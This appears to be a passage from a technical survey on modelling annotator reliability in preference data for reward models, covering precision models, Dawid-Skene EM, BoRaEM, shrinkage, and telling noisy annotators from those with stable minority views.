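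Comparing responses to different prompts would link the prompts' scales directly. Suppose annotators compare both responses to a prompt with the same response z to another prompt. The log-odds of beating z are 1.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one, so the gap between them is 2. If their direct comparison gives log-odds of only 1, comparisons within the prompt are twice as noisy as those between prompts. This works only if all comparisons between prompts have the same noise and people can judge whether a good proof is better than a mediocre poem. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons considerably improved reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar, but they did not test whether the comparisons separated noise from gaps.

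Ratings can, in principle, put responses to all prompts on the same scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that ratings contain information that comparisons lack. They trained one model on full helpfulness ratings and another only on the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt, then had each select the best 30% of responses across all prompts. In the larger of two model sizes, the first model's selection scored 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, although the model was slightly worse at ordering responses within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). The ratings helped by determining the offset b(x). They could also determine the scale c(x) if a point represented the same difference in quality on every prompt.

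However, *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators compress a 100-point scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. If each prompt has different raters, these habits are as hard to separate from the prompt's scale as the raters' precisions were.

A middle course is to ask whether one response is better than another by at least a stated margin m. If the log-odds of a yes are (d − m)/τ(x) for an annotator with precision 1, asking about two margins on the same pair determines both the gap d and the temperature τ(x). For example, log-odds of 1 for "better at all" and 0.5 for "better by at least one point" imply a temperature of 2 and a gap of 2. Khorasani and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with known margins determine a prompt's temperature unless each response can be given a number so that every margin equals the difference between its pair's numbers. For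 three responses compared in all three pairs, a margin of 1 on every pair works. Margins of 1 between the first and second responses, 1 between the second and third, and 2 between the first and third do not, because they add up as the gaps do.

Existing labels of preference strength are less useful than this theorem might suggest. Excluding responses compared with themselves, only 12 prompts in the researchers' HelpSteer3 data and none in HelpSteer2 met the condition on margins. Strength labels still predict agreement. When the other annotators of a pair all slightly favored one response, another annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time, compared with 100% when they favored it more strongly. But as the researchers point out, a strong preference may reflect either a large gap or one that is large relative to the noise, and only the first would help.

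Response times are easier to collect. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information in those cases. In a common psychological model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If the threshold is fixed, raising the log-odds from 4 to 6 changes the choice rate only from 98.2% to 99.8% but cuts the average decision time by about 31%. However, multiplying the strength of the evidence, its noise and the threshold by the same constant changes neither choices nor times. Separating noise from gaps therefore requires assuming that something stays fixed across prompts, such as the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding.

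Response times also depend on reading speed and task complexity. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of times within a group, such as one annotator's labels, and assumes that a faster choice in that group means a stronger preference. In simulations, the method matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61–83% as many labels. If people also take longer on noisy prompts, the order of their times reflects d/τ(x), which the choices already reveal.

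### Assigning annotators

Developers can't do much about noisy prompts when they assign work, but they can avoid confusing differences between crews with differences between prompts. Suppose one crew with precision 2 labels all the coding prompts and another with precision 0.5 labels all the medical ones. If every true gap is 1, the log-odds are 2 for coding and 0.5 for medical, so the medical gaps look a quarter as large. If the crews swap a tenth of their pairs, the second crew's log-odds on coding are also 0.5, compared with 2 for the first crew. The difference is then clearly due to the crews, and dividing the log-odds by each crew's precision makes the gaps equal.

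Each annotator should work across topics, and some pairs should go to several annotators. These shared pairs, like golden questions that test discernment, should have a moderate gap in quality between the two responses. If the responses are equally good, annotators choose at random, and their choices don't help compare their reliability.

A developer cannot compare two annotators' attention rates from their shared pairs alone if each labels a pair only once. The theorem assumes that the developer knows each annotator's choice probability on each pair, but with one label from each of two people, the developer learns only how often they agree. Under the flip model, that agreement rate is A = (1 + c̄η_kη_l)/2, with c̄ as in the expert checks, and the developer cannot separate the two attention rates in it. A third annotator makes the comparison possible. If the third agrees with the first on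 70% of pairs and with the second on 60%, the margins 2A − 1 are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first annotator's attention rate is twice the second's.

With 10,000 pairs and 40 annotators, having three people label each of 500 pairs adds 1,000 labels, or 10%. Each annotator then judges about 38 shared pairs, which gives about 75 comparisons with other annotators' labels. From these, the developer can estimate a margin of 0.4 with a standard error of roughly 0.1. That is enough to identify someone who guesses most of the time, but not to rank the good annotators. The developer can make the estimates more precise by using the shared reward network to compare each annotator's labels with a reward fitted to everyone else's.

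Choosing the annotators for each shared pair at random is best. A chain in which each annotator shares pairs only with the next would satisfy the theorem, but errors build up along it. With 40 annotators and independent errors, the log ratio of the first and last annotators' precisions would have a standard error about six times as large as the log ratio for adjacent annotators.

Some topics need specialists, so full mixing may be impractical. A few annotators who work on both topics can put the rewards on a common scale, provided they are equally precise on both. If their precision changes with the topic, this no longer works, because multiplying all rewards on medical prompts by a constant and dividing everyone's medical precision by it leaves every choice probability unchanged. Overlap still shows which annotators are more precise within medicine, but comparing the size of reward gaps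 in medicine and coding requires an outside anchor, such as ratings that mean the same thing in both topics.

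## Fitting reliability and reward together

Once a developer has a suitable assignment of annotators and a rule for the unit, they still have to estimate the rewards and each annotator's precision. Most methods alternate between the two, because each is easy to estimate when the other is known. If the rewards are known, an annotator's precision is the slope that best predicts their choices. If the precisions are known, the rewards come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in which each reward gap is multiplied by the annotator's precision, γ_k.

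### The procedure

The steps below fit the precision model. Each label records a winner, a loser and an annotator k. The variable g is the winner's fitted reward minus the loser's.

1. Set aside about a tenth of the labels. If the reward is a neural network, set aside whole prompts.
2. Start with all rewards equal and all precisions at 1. A common positive start assumes that most annotators are right more often than wrong.
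3. Hold the precisions fixed and find the rewards that minimize the sum of −ln σ(γ_k g), plus a small penalty on large rewards.
4. Hold the rewards fixed. For each annotator, find the γ_k that minimizes the same sum over that person's labels, plus a penalty for straying from the average precision. This is a logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept.
5. Subtract the mean from the rewards, divide them by their standard deviation s, and multiply every precision by s. With a neural network, compute the mean and s on a fixed set of responses.
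6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the average log-likelihood improves by less than a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶.
7. Predict the held-out labels with σ(γ_k g) and compare the average loss with that of a pooled fit.

The last step should use loss rather than accuracy, because changing a positive precision changes how confident a prediction is but not which response it favors. Held-out labels also share any bias the annotators have in common, so a few known answers are still useful.

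A large network can memorize the training labels. Its rewards then match every annotator's labels, and all the annotators look precise in step 4. The developer can avoid this by splitting the prompts in two, training a reward on each half, and using each reward to estimate precisions on the other half.

### One round of expectation-maximization

The alternation is easiest to follow in Dawid and Skene's model, which has hidden true labels instead of rewards. They fit it with *expectation-maximization* (EM). The expectation step uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each possible true label. The maximization step then re-estimates the error rates, weighting each possible label by its probability.

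Suppose annotators A, B and C each judge four pairs, and each annotator has a single correct-label rate q. Before any votes are counted, the two responses in a pair are equally likely to be better. The first guess at the probability that y₁ is better is the share of votes for y₁.

| Pair | A | B | C | Share of votes for y₁ | Probability of y₁ after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | y₁ | y₁ | 100% | 89% |
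| 2 | y₁ | y₁ | y₂ | 67% | 81% |
| 3 | y₂ | y₂ | y₁ | 33% | 19% |
| 4 | y₁ | y₂ | y₂ | 33% | 32% |

According to the first guess, A's four labels are correct with probabilities 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Their average, 0.67, is the new estimate of A's rate. The same calculation gives 0.75 for B and 0.58 for C.

At these rates, the odds of being right are 2 to 1 for A, 3 to 1 for B and 1.4 to 1 for C. On pair 2, A and B chose y₁ and C chose y₂, so the odds in favor of y₁ are 2 × 3/1.4, or 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. On pair 4, only A chose y₁, so the odds are 2/(3 × 1.4), or 0.48 to 1, a probability of 32%. This completes one round.

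EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but estimates with a higher likelihood are not always better. In this example, C's rate falls below ½ in the second round, so each of C's votes begins to count as evidence for the response C rejected. By the fourth round, y₁ is ahead on pair 4, although two of the three annotators chose y₂. The rates then approach 1 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. These values imply that A never errs and that C is usually wrong, but they are based on only four pairs.

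A simple remedy is to add imaginary pairs to each annotator's record. With four extra pairs per person, three right and one wrong, the rates settle near 0.76, 0.80 and 0.60, and y₂ stays ahead on pair 4, with a probability of about 66%.

EM can also fit the flip model. One replaces the even prior odds with e^g, where g is now the fitted reward gap between y₁ and y₂, and adds a step that refits the rewards to the new probabilities.

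### Gradient steps

Jin and colleagues fit the precision model by gradient descent. Let e = 1 − σ(γ_k g), which is near 0 for an expected label and near 1 for a surprising one. With step size η, each label raises the winner's reward by ηγ_k e, lowers the loser's by the same amount, and changes the annotator's precision by ηge.

Suppose an annotator picks a response whose fitted reward is 1 lower than the other's, so g = −1. If the annotator's precision is 2, then e is 0.88 and the label changes each reward by 1.76η. If the precision is 0.5, then e is 0.62 and the label changes each reward by only 0.31η. The precision also falls, by 0.88η in the first case and 0.62η in the second.

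The published loss averages over each annotator's labels, then over annotators, so a label from someone who supplied 20 counts ten times as much as one from someone who supplied 200. This makes no difference in the paper's analysis, where everyone supplies the same number, but a developer with uneven data should average over all labels at once.

The loss is convex in the rewards for fixed precisions and in the precisions for fixed rewards, but not in both together. The convergence theorem therefore covers only starting points close to the truth. From there, each round shrinks the distance to the true values by a constant factor until only sampling error remains. For n items and m annotators with k labels each, the squared sampling error, summed over all rewards and precisions, is of order n² log(mn²)/(mk). Doubling the number of labels per annotator halves this bound.

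The theorem covers few realistic cases. In its Bradley-Terry version, the starting point must lie within half of the smallest precision in the pool, measured over all the parameters together. An annotator who guesses at random has precision 0, so one such annotator reduces the allowed distance to zero. The simulation with precisions of 10 and 0.25 started much too far away to meet this condition, although the method worked well there. The constants in another condition imply more than 400,000 annotators per item.

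The algorithm centers the rewards but never fixes their scale, so the theorem's guarantee holds at best up to a scale factor. The good simulation results are a better reason to use the method than the theorem is.

### Weighted least squares

Shejole and colleagues fit the same model faster with an algorithm called BoRaEM. The logistic curve is awkward because its logarithm is not quadratic, so there is no direct formula for the best rewards. They get around this by adding a random *auxiliary variable* ω to each label, using the identity

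σ(z) = ½e^(z/2) · E[e^(−ωz²/2)],

where ω follows a known distribution (the Pólya-Gamma). If ω were observed, the log-likelihood of a label would be z/2 − ωz²/2 plus a constant. This is quadratic in z, which here stands for γ_k g.

The expectation step replaces ω with its average given the current estimates. For label i, by annotator k, this is

κ_i = tanh(γ_k g_i/2)/(2γ_k g_i),

or ¼ when the gap is zero. The maximization step is then a weighted least-squares problem:

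minimize Σ κ_i γ_k² (g_i − 1/(2κ_i γ_k))².

With the rewards fixed, the best precision for annotator k is

γ_k = Σ g_i/(2 Σ κ_i g_i²),

summed over that person's labels. With the precisions fixed, the rewards solve one linear equation for each response y:

Σ κ_i γ_k² (r̂(y) − r̂(opponent)) = ½(Σ_wins γ_k − Σ_losses γ_k).

The sum on the left covers every comparison that includes y. The algorithm alternates between these two updates several times, then recomputes κ.

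Suppose an annotator has judged ten pairs, each with a fitted gap of 1, and picked the better response in eight. The sum of g_i is 8 − 2 = 6. Starting from a precision of 0.8, κ is 0.237 and the update gives 6/(2 × 2.37) = 1.26. With the rewards held fixed, the next round gives 1.36, and the estimates approach ln 4, or 1.39, the log-odds of being right 80% of the time.

An implementation should start by updating the rewards. The published pseudocode updates the precisions first, but the default settings start all rewards at zero. Every g_i would then be zero, so all the precisions would become zero and later updates would change nothing.

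BoRaEM's guarantee is also narrow. The likelihood rises until the estimates reach a stationary point, which need not be the best solution. A further theorem bounds how far each maximization step can end from its own optimum, but it assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and precisions between −1 and 1. Under those limits, even the best annotator would be right at most 55% of the time. The proof also relies on two conditions that contradict each other. It needs many more labels than the number of annotators times the number of items, but it assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, which keeps the number of labels below that product.

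The linear equations give each response its own reward, so they need data in which each response appears in many comparisons. With ordinary language-model data, a developer can keep the formula for the precisions but has to train the reward network by gradient descent, multiplying the reward gap in the usual loss by γ_k.

### What a label is worth

When two responses are close, κ is about ¼, and the least-squares problem treats a label as a measurement of the gap, with value 2/γ in the direction of the chosen response and weight γ²/4. A noisy annotator's choice therefore implies a larger gap but gets a much smaller weight. A vote's influence on the estimate is the product of value and weight, γ/2, so a vote at precision 2 has four times the influence of a vote at precision 0.5 and outweighs three such votes on the other side.

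On close pairs, the information a label gives about the reward gap grows as the square of the annotator's precision γ, so one label at precision 2 is as informative as 16 labels at precision 0.5. This advantage shrinks as the true gap d grows, because the Fisher information is γ²σ(γd)σ(−γd).

| True gap | Information at γ = 2 | Information at γ = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 16 |
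| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.26 |

When the reward gap between two responses exceeds about 2.2, the noisy annotator's labels reveal more about the size of the gap than the precise annotator's do. The precise annotator picks the better response almost every time whether the gap is 3 or 5, while the noisy annotator's error rate still changes noticeably between the two. The precise annotator's labels are still more reliable for identifying the better response.

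The same approach shows how many extra labels pooling requires. On close pairs, the pooled fit recovers γ̄ times the gap, which gives information of γ̄²/4 per label. Weighting gives the average of γ²/4, which is larger by a factor of 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of the precisions divided by their mean. If half the labels have precision 2 and half have 0.5, v is 0.6 and pooling needs 36% more labels for the same accuracy. If v is only 0.2, it needs 4% more. Modeling reliability therefore helps considerably when annotators differ greatly in precision, but makes little difference on close pairs when their precisions are similar.

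Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, state a general theorem that modeling unequal precisions gives estimates with lower variance than a pooled fit does. Comparing the two variances makes sense only if both fits measure reward in the same unit. When all the true precisions are well below 1, a pooled fit that sets every precision γ to 1 shrinks every reward, and so shrinks the variance too. Setting the average precision to 1, an option the paper suggests, removes this problem on close pairs.

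### Gains on real data

BoRaEM barely improves on pooling for FaceAge, the photograph data whose organizers had already screened the workers. The gain is larger for the reading-difficulty data, where no screening is known to have taken place.

| Method | FaceAge: pairs in the right order | Reading difficulty: pairs in the right order | Time on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
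| Crowd-BT (flip model) | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Precision model, gradient steps | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| Precision model, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

The methods in the last two rows fit the same model, so their nearly equal accuracy is expected. BoRaEM's advantage over gradient steps is speed. FaceAge has about 55 comparisons per photograph, so sampling error is probably not the main source of mistakes. Weighting annotators cannot correct mistakes that occur because some people look older or younger than they are.

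The gains grow as artificial spammers are added to the FaceAge pool. Shejole and colleagues simulated annotators who choose at random, annotators who always pick one side, annotators who deliberately choose the worse item, and an equal mix of all three. The precision models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

With few labels per person, the extra parameters can make the results worse. In one set of simulations, 500 workers with precisions between 0 and 1 compared 100 items. At 2,000 labels, or four per worker, the pooled fit ordered the items better than BoRaEM, the gradient method or Crowd-BT. With plenty of labels, the reliability models did better. When some workers had negative precision, they did better even at four labels per worker, because pooling fails badly in that case.

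Simulations by Jin and colleagues show the same trade-off with nine annotators and 20 items. The table gives Kendall's tau.

| Precisions (three annotators, six annotators) | Labels per annotator | Pooled fit | Precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 76 | 0.820 | 0.807 |
| 2.5 and 1 | 76 | 0.708 | 0.702 |
| 2.5 and 0.25 | 76 | 0.575 | 0.665 |
| 2.5 and 1 | 304 | 0.863 | 0.875 |

With about 76 labels per annotator, the benefit of accounting for a tenfold difference in precision outweighed the error added by estimating it, but the benefit of accounting for a 2.5-fold difference did not.

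With sparse data, the fit can also settle on the wrong sign. In a version where a third of the annotators labeled backward and the precisions had magnitudes of 5 and 0.25, the precision model's average tau at 76 labels was 0.709, compared with 0.305 for pooling. But the standard deviation across runs was 0.38, probably because some runs ended with the order reversed.

### Safeguards for thin data

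These results follow from how slowly an estimate of precision improves with more labels. For an annotator with precision near 1 who judges pairs with a reward gap of 1, the standard error after n labels is about 2.3/√n, even if the rewards are known. This gives 1.1 after 4 labels, 0.5 after 20 and 0.16 after 200. If real precisions vary by only 0.3 between annotators, most of the variation between estimates based on 20 labels is noise.

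*Shrinkage* reduces this noise by pulling each estimate toward a common value. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between people, the best compromise after 20 labels moves only about a quarter of the way from the average to the annotator's own estimate. After 200 labels, it moves about 78% of the way. In BoRaEM's update, shrinkage toward the average precision γ̄ gives

γ_k = (½ Σ g_i + γ̄/τ²)/(Σ κ_i g_i² + 1/τ²),

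where τ is the expected spread of precisions between people. The developer can choose τ by its loss on held-out labels. An annotator with no labels gets the average, and if τ is very small, everyone does and the fit becomes an ordinary pooled one.

BoRaEM shrinks precisions toward zero. In the earlier example of eight correct choices out of ten, its default setting lowers the estimate from 1.39 to 0.90. With 80 correct out of 100, it lowers the estimate only to 1.31. Shrinking toward zero is cautious if many newcomers are spammers. If most are competent, it gives too little weight to people who have supplied only a few labels, and shrinking toward the average is better.

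Another safeguard is to limit how far apart the precisions can be. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, do this for MENTAT, a data set of decisions in psychiatric care. Eight clinicians rated how valid each of five possible answers was, for 57 questions about emergencies and record-keeping. The researchers turned the ratings into pairwise choices and fitted

P(i beats j) = σ(c_k + γ_k(r_i − r_j)),

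with an offset c_k and a slope γ_k for each clinician. The slope is the precision. They penalized its squared distance from 1 and kept it between 0.5 and 2, so a label from the most precise clinician can carry at most 16 times as much information on a close pair as one from the least precise. This prevents the fit from explaining contradictory answers by trusting one person almost completely, as EM did with annotator A. The results did not change significantly without the bounds, which suggests that the penalty was already enough.

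The offset is harder to justify. The probabilities that i beats j and that j beats i should add up to one, but with a nonzero offset they do so only if the order in which the answers are listed means something, such as their position on the screen. If the data always list the winner first, a positive offset improves the fit without revealing anything about the answers. All eight fitted offsets were positive. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to favor one answer over all the others, but it may come from how they listed the pairs. A developer who copies the method should leave the offset out or tie it to screen position.

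The hierarchical fit matched the researchers' intended answers better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit did. It always ranked the intended answer in the top three, while the Bradley-Terry fit ranked it last at least once. The researchers acknowledge that this is not an ideal test, since they designed the questions to have several defensible answers.

The results also depend on the penalty on the rewards. To stop rewards from growing without limit, Jin and colleagues add an imaginary item with reward 0 that wins once and loses once against every real item. On the reading data, changing the weight of these comparisons moved Crowd-BT's tau between 0.349 and 0.374, a much wider range than the gap between the best results for Crowd-BT and the precision model. The researchers selected these best results using the true reading levels. A developer without true answers would have to choose the weight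 using held-out labels, so a small advantage for one model in a published table may not carry over.

### Dropping annotators or weighting them

Many developers remove annotators who score poorly on checks. On close pairs, this often gives most of the benefit of ideal weighting. Suppose again that half the labels have precision 2 and half have precision 0.5. Dropping the noisy half loses about 6% of the information that ideal weighting would keep, while pooling everyone equally loses about 26%. Dropping a small group is better than pooling it with equal weight if the group is less than about half as precise as everyone else.

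Weighting is still preferable to dropping annotators when the reliability estimates are reasonably good. It uses the labels of people just below any cutoff, and a small error in a weight does little harm, whereas the same error near a cutoff can discard all of someone's labels. Weighting can also recover information from people who label backward, by giving them a negative precision. Dropping annotators is riskier if they were the only ones to judge some topic, or if they judged carefully by different standards.

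### Taking only the order

Aggregate-then-Calibrate, a method from Xie and colleagues, first fits the precision model and keeps the resulting order of the items but not the spacing of their rewards. It then takes scores from another source, such as a predictive model, and changes them as little as possible so that they follow that order. This second step, called *isotonic regression*, replaces neighboring scores with their average when they are in the wrong order.

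Suppose the comparisons rank four items from worst to best as A, B, D, C, and the model scores A, B, C and D at 12, 22, 29 and 31. The scores for C and D contradict the ranking, so both become 30. The final scores follow the order people gave and keep the model's spacing wherever the two are compatible.

In one experiment, 300 people compared 30 images by the number of dots in them, while a simple program counted the dots in damaged copies. The program's mean squared error was 11.75. Adjusting its counts to match the order from a precision model reduced the error to 9.61, and using the order from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reduced it to 9.73, so most of the improvement did not depend on modeling reliability. For the reading data, the researchers made model scores by adding noise to the true levels. The precision model's order gave a tau of 0.410 and the pooled order gave 0.373, but the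 squared error was about 8.1 with both.

The paper proves that the adjusted scores are closer to the truth than the model's original scores if the order is entirely correct and the original scores violate it. The reading data are far from meeting this condition, since the precision model ordered only about 69% of pairs correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the improvement on those data, which is an experimental result.

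This method suits a fixed set of items that already has a trustworthy scale. It cannot assign a reward to a new response or correct wrong gaps between the outside scores. If those scores come from a pooled reward model, any large gaps that the model compressed stay compressed wherever the order was already right. Where the order was wrong, averaging makes the scores equal, so training a policy on them would not favor the better response.

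## Telling unreliable annotators from those who disagree

The reliability models described so far assume that careful annotators would all rank the responses in the same order. When that is false, the models still treat every departure from the common order as a mistake, so they can rate people as unreliable for holding a different opinion.

Suppose each pair contains a concise response, A, and a detailed one, B. 70% of annotators have a stable preference for A, and 30% have a stable preference for B. All are equally careful and pick their favorite 90% of the time. The pool then chooses A 66% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts A's score ln(66/34), or 0.66, above B's. A precision model predicts the individual labels better by giving the majority a precision of 1 and the minority a precision of −1. It puts A's score 2.20 above B's, which is the gap for the majority alone, because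 it counts each minority vote for B as evidence for A. If the developer rules out negative precision, the minority's precision becomes 0 and its labels are ignored, but the gap is still 2.20.

When the two groups disagree on only some pairs, minority annotators look careless rather than adversarial. Suppose the groups have opposite favorites on 40% of pairs and the same favorite on the rest. A minority annotator then picks the majority's favorite 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). With enough labels per pair, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate this person's correct-label rate at about 0.58, compared with 0.9 for someone in the majority. A minority annotator's vote would get a weight of 0.32, and a majority annotator's 2.20. The minority supplies 30% of the labels but gets only 6% of the total weight, and it loses influence even on pairs where both groups agree.

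Specialists run into a similar problem. A pharmacist might be the only one of ten annotators who knows the correct doses. If the other nine usually prefer a fluent answer with the wrong dose, the method treats that answer as the true winner and records an error for the pharmacist. If dosage questions make up a tenth of the work, and the pharmacist agrees with the group on 5% of those and 90% of the rest, the pharmacist's overall agreement rate is about 82%, which doesn't look unusual.

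Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested the minority case in a simulation. They divided 150 annotators into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, gave each group its own correct labels, and collected five labels on each of 500 items. As the share of items that divided the groups rose, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three other standard methods recovered fewer of the minority's correct labels, while staying accurate for the majority. Their own method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate correct label for each group and recovered most of the labels for both. Its estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one correct label per item. But NUTMEG requires the developer to specify each annotator's group, and in this simulation the correct labels differed only between those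 groups. The method also overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

A developer who doesn't know the groups can compare how often annotators contradict each other with how often they contradict themselves. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring both, and its review of language-processing research found that papers rarely report the second.

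Let p_k be the probability that annotator k picks A on a given pair, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. Labels from two randomly chosen annotators differ with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). Two independent labels from annotator k differ with probability 2p_k(1 − p_k), which averages to 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2Var(p_k) across annotators. Subtracting this average from the first rate gives twice the variance of p_k. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove an equivalent result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and show that this variance can't be determined from anonymous single labels.

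On the pairs that divide the 70/30 pool, two different annotators disagree 45% of the time, but the same annotator asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. If every annotator instead picked A 66% of the time, both rates would be 45%. A gets 66% of the votes in both cases.

Annotators may agree with their own repeated judgments more often than with each other's, but this doesn't prove that anyone prefers B. The same difference appears when annotators share a ranking but have unequal precision. If half the pool picks A over B 98% of the time and the other half picks at random, the two agreement rates differ by about 12 percentage points. The developer therefore also has to look at each annotator's choices.

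Ines and Tomas are invented annotators. Ines pays little attention and has a 58% chance of picking the group's favorite on any pair. Tomas belongs to a minority that disagrees with the majority on 40% of pairs.

| | Agrees with the group's favorite | Agrees with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 58% | 51% |
| Tomas | 58% | 82% |

A model with one correct-label rate per person would give both annotators the same score. With 100 repeated pairs each, the standard errors in the last column are about 5 and 4 points, so the repeats clearly distinguish the two annotators.

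Random errors around the group's ranking cannot explain Tomas's results. An annotator who shares that ranking picks the group's favorite with probability p of at least ½ on every pair. If their errors are independent each time, they give the same label twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals p − (2p − 1)(1 − p) and so never exceeds p. Over many pairs, such an annotator cannot agree with their own earlier labels more often than with the group's favorites, yet Tomas's self-agreement is 24 points higher than his agreement with the group. The comparison has to use the favorite of a sizable group, because comparing Tomas with one other annotator would mix in that person's random errors, which can make even a good annotator look like a dissenter.

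Low agreement on both measures suggests noise, which may come from close calls rather than carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the paper interprets as indecision. Saravanan and colleagues propose letting annotators decline to choose on some items. The developer should ask further questions if many decline, personalize the model if few decline but stable differences are large, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. Their simulations used 512 ordinary labels for each question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with the option to decline. Ordinary preference data never have nearly that many labels for a single pair, so a developer would have to average over all the pairs on a topic.

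An annotator who, like Tomas, agrees often with their own earlier choices but rarely with the group probably differs from the group in a stable way. Tomas may have different values, know more about the subject, read the instructions differently or have a consistent bias, such as toward longer responses. Asking Tomas to judge the same pairs again won't show which of these is the cause. An expert could check the facts in the disputed responses, or the developer could edit a pair so that both responses have the same length and see whether Tomas's choice changes.

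### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two data sets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. On 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators favored different responses and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. The researchers read 100 such pairs from each set and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes.

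| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

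Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the texts and did not retest the annotators. If one response is much longer than the other, a disagreement over the pair will look like a dispute about length even if one annotator wasn't reading. The categories show what careful people could have disagreed about, but not how many of the disagreements came from carelessness.

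The same researchers found that ordinary reward models do not distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it favored an average probability of 79% on agreed pairs and 80% on divided ones. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, but still did not separate the two groups. A small difference between the fitted rewards of two responses is therefore a poor sign that annotators disagree. A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response did somewhat better. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it identified the divided one about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%.

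In MultiPref, two of the four annotators on each pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were screened experts, so the two groups can also be compared. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared their verdicts on the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too, which avoided the need for a rule to settle splits within a group. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other cases of disagreement one group called a tie. Jha made a similar comparison between the authors of MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, and recruited experts. Their verdicts differed on 30.5% of 246 items, and they named opposite winners on 8.5%.

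These figures do not establish that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose each of the four annotators, expert or crowdworker, independently has an 80% chance of picking the same one of the two responses. Among pairs where both groups are unanimous, the groups would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. The experts on MultiPref disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, so chance could have played a large part. A better test would check whether an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two experts or two crowdworkers do.

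Another of Jha's results is harder to explain as noise on close calls. Under the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement should shrink as the gap in quality between two responses grows. Jha divided the pairs into three groups by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the responses. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models, 50% in the middle group and 51% for the most unequal models. However, the overall quality of two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two particular responses.

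Jha tested three AI judges, and all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Scoring annotators by their agreement with one of these judges would therefore tend to mark the experts down. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs, so retests of a judge should include a swap.

### Error, evidence or a legitimate say

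Whether a stable disagreement counts as noise depends on why the developer consulted annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the developers, who don't have time to label everything themselves. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing contractors. On this view, any departure from the developers' standard is an error, however thoughtful. The flip and precision models are both compatible with this view, including versions that reverse someone's labels, as long as the developers' own labels define what is correct. Coyne thinks extension suits matters such as tone, and it keeps responsibility for the result with the company. But he objects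 that for more important choices it gives a few developers power over everyone else.

Annotators can also supply evidence about something the developers don't know. If the question is whether a dosage is correct, a reliability model is appropriate, but each annotator's precision should depend on the topic and be estimated from checked answers. Agreement with the majority is a poor substitute for those answers. Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for trusting a majority, assumes that people make independent mistakes and are right more often than wrong, and the pharmacist's nine colleagues don't meet the second condition. If the question is whether a community would find a joke offensive, the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. A noise model can then correct for inattention, but it needs a separate reward for each person or group.

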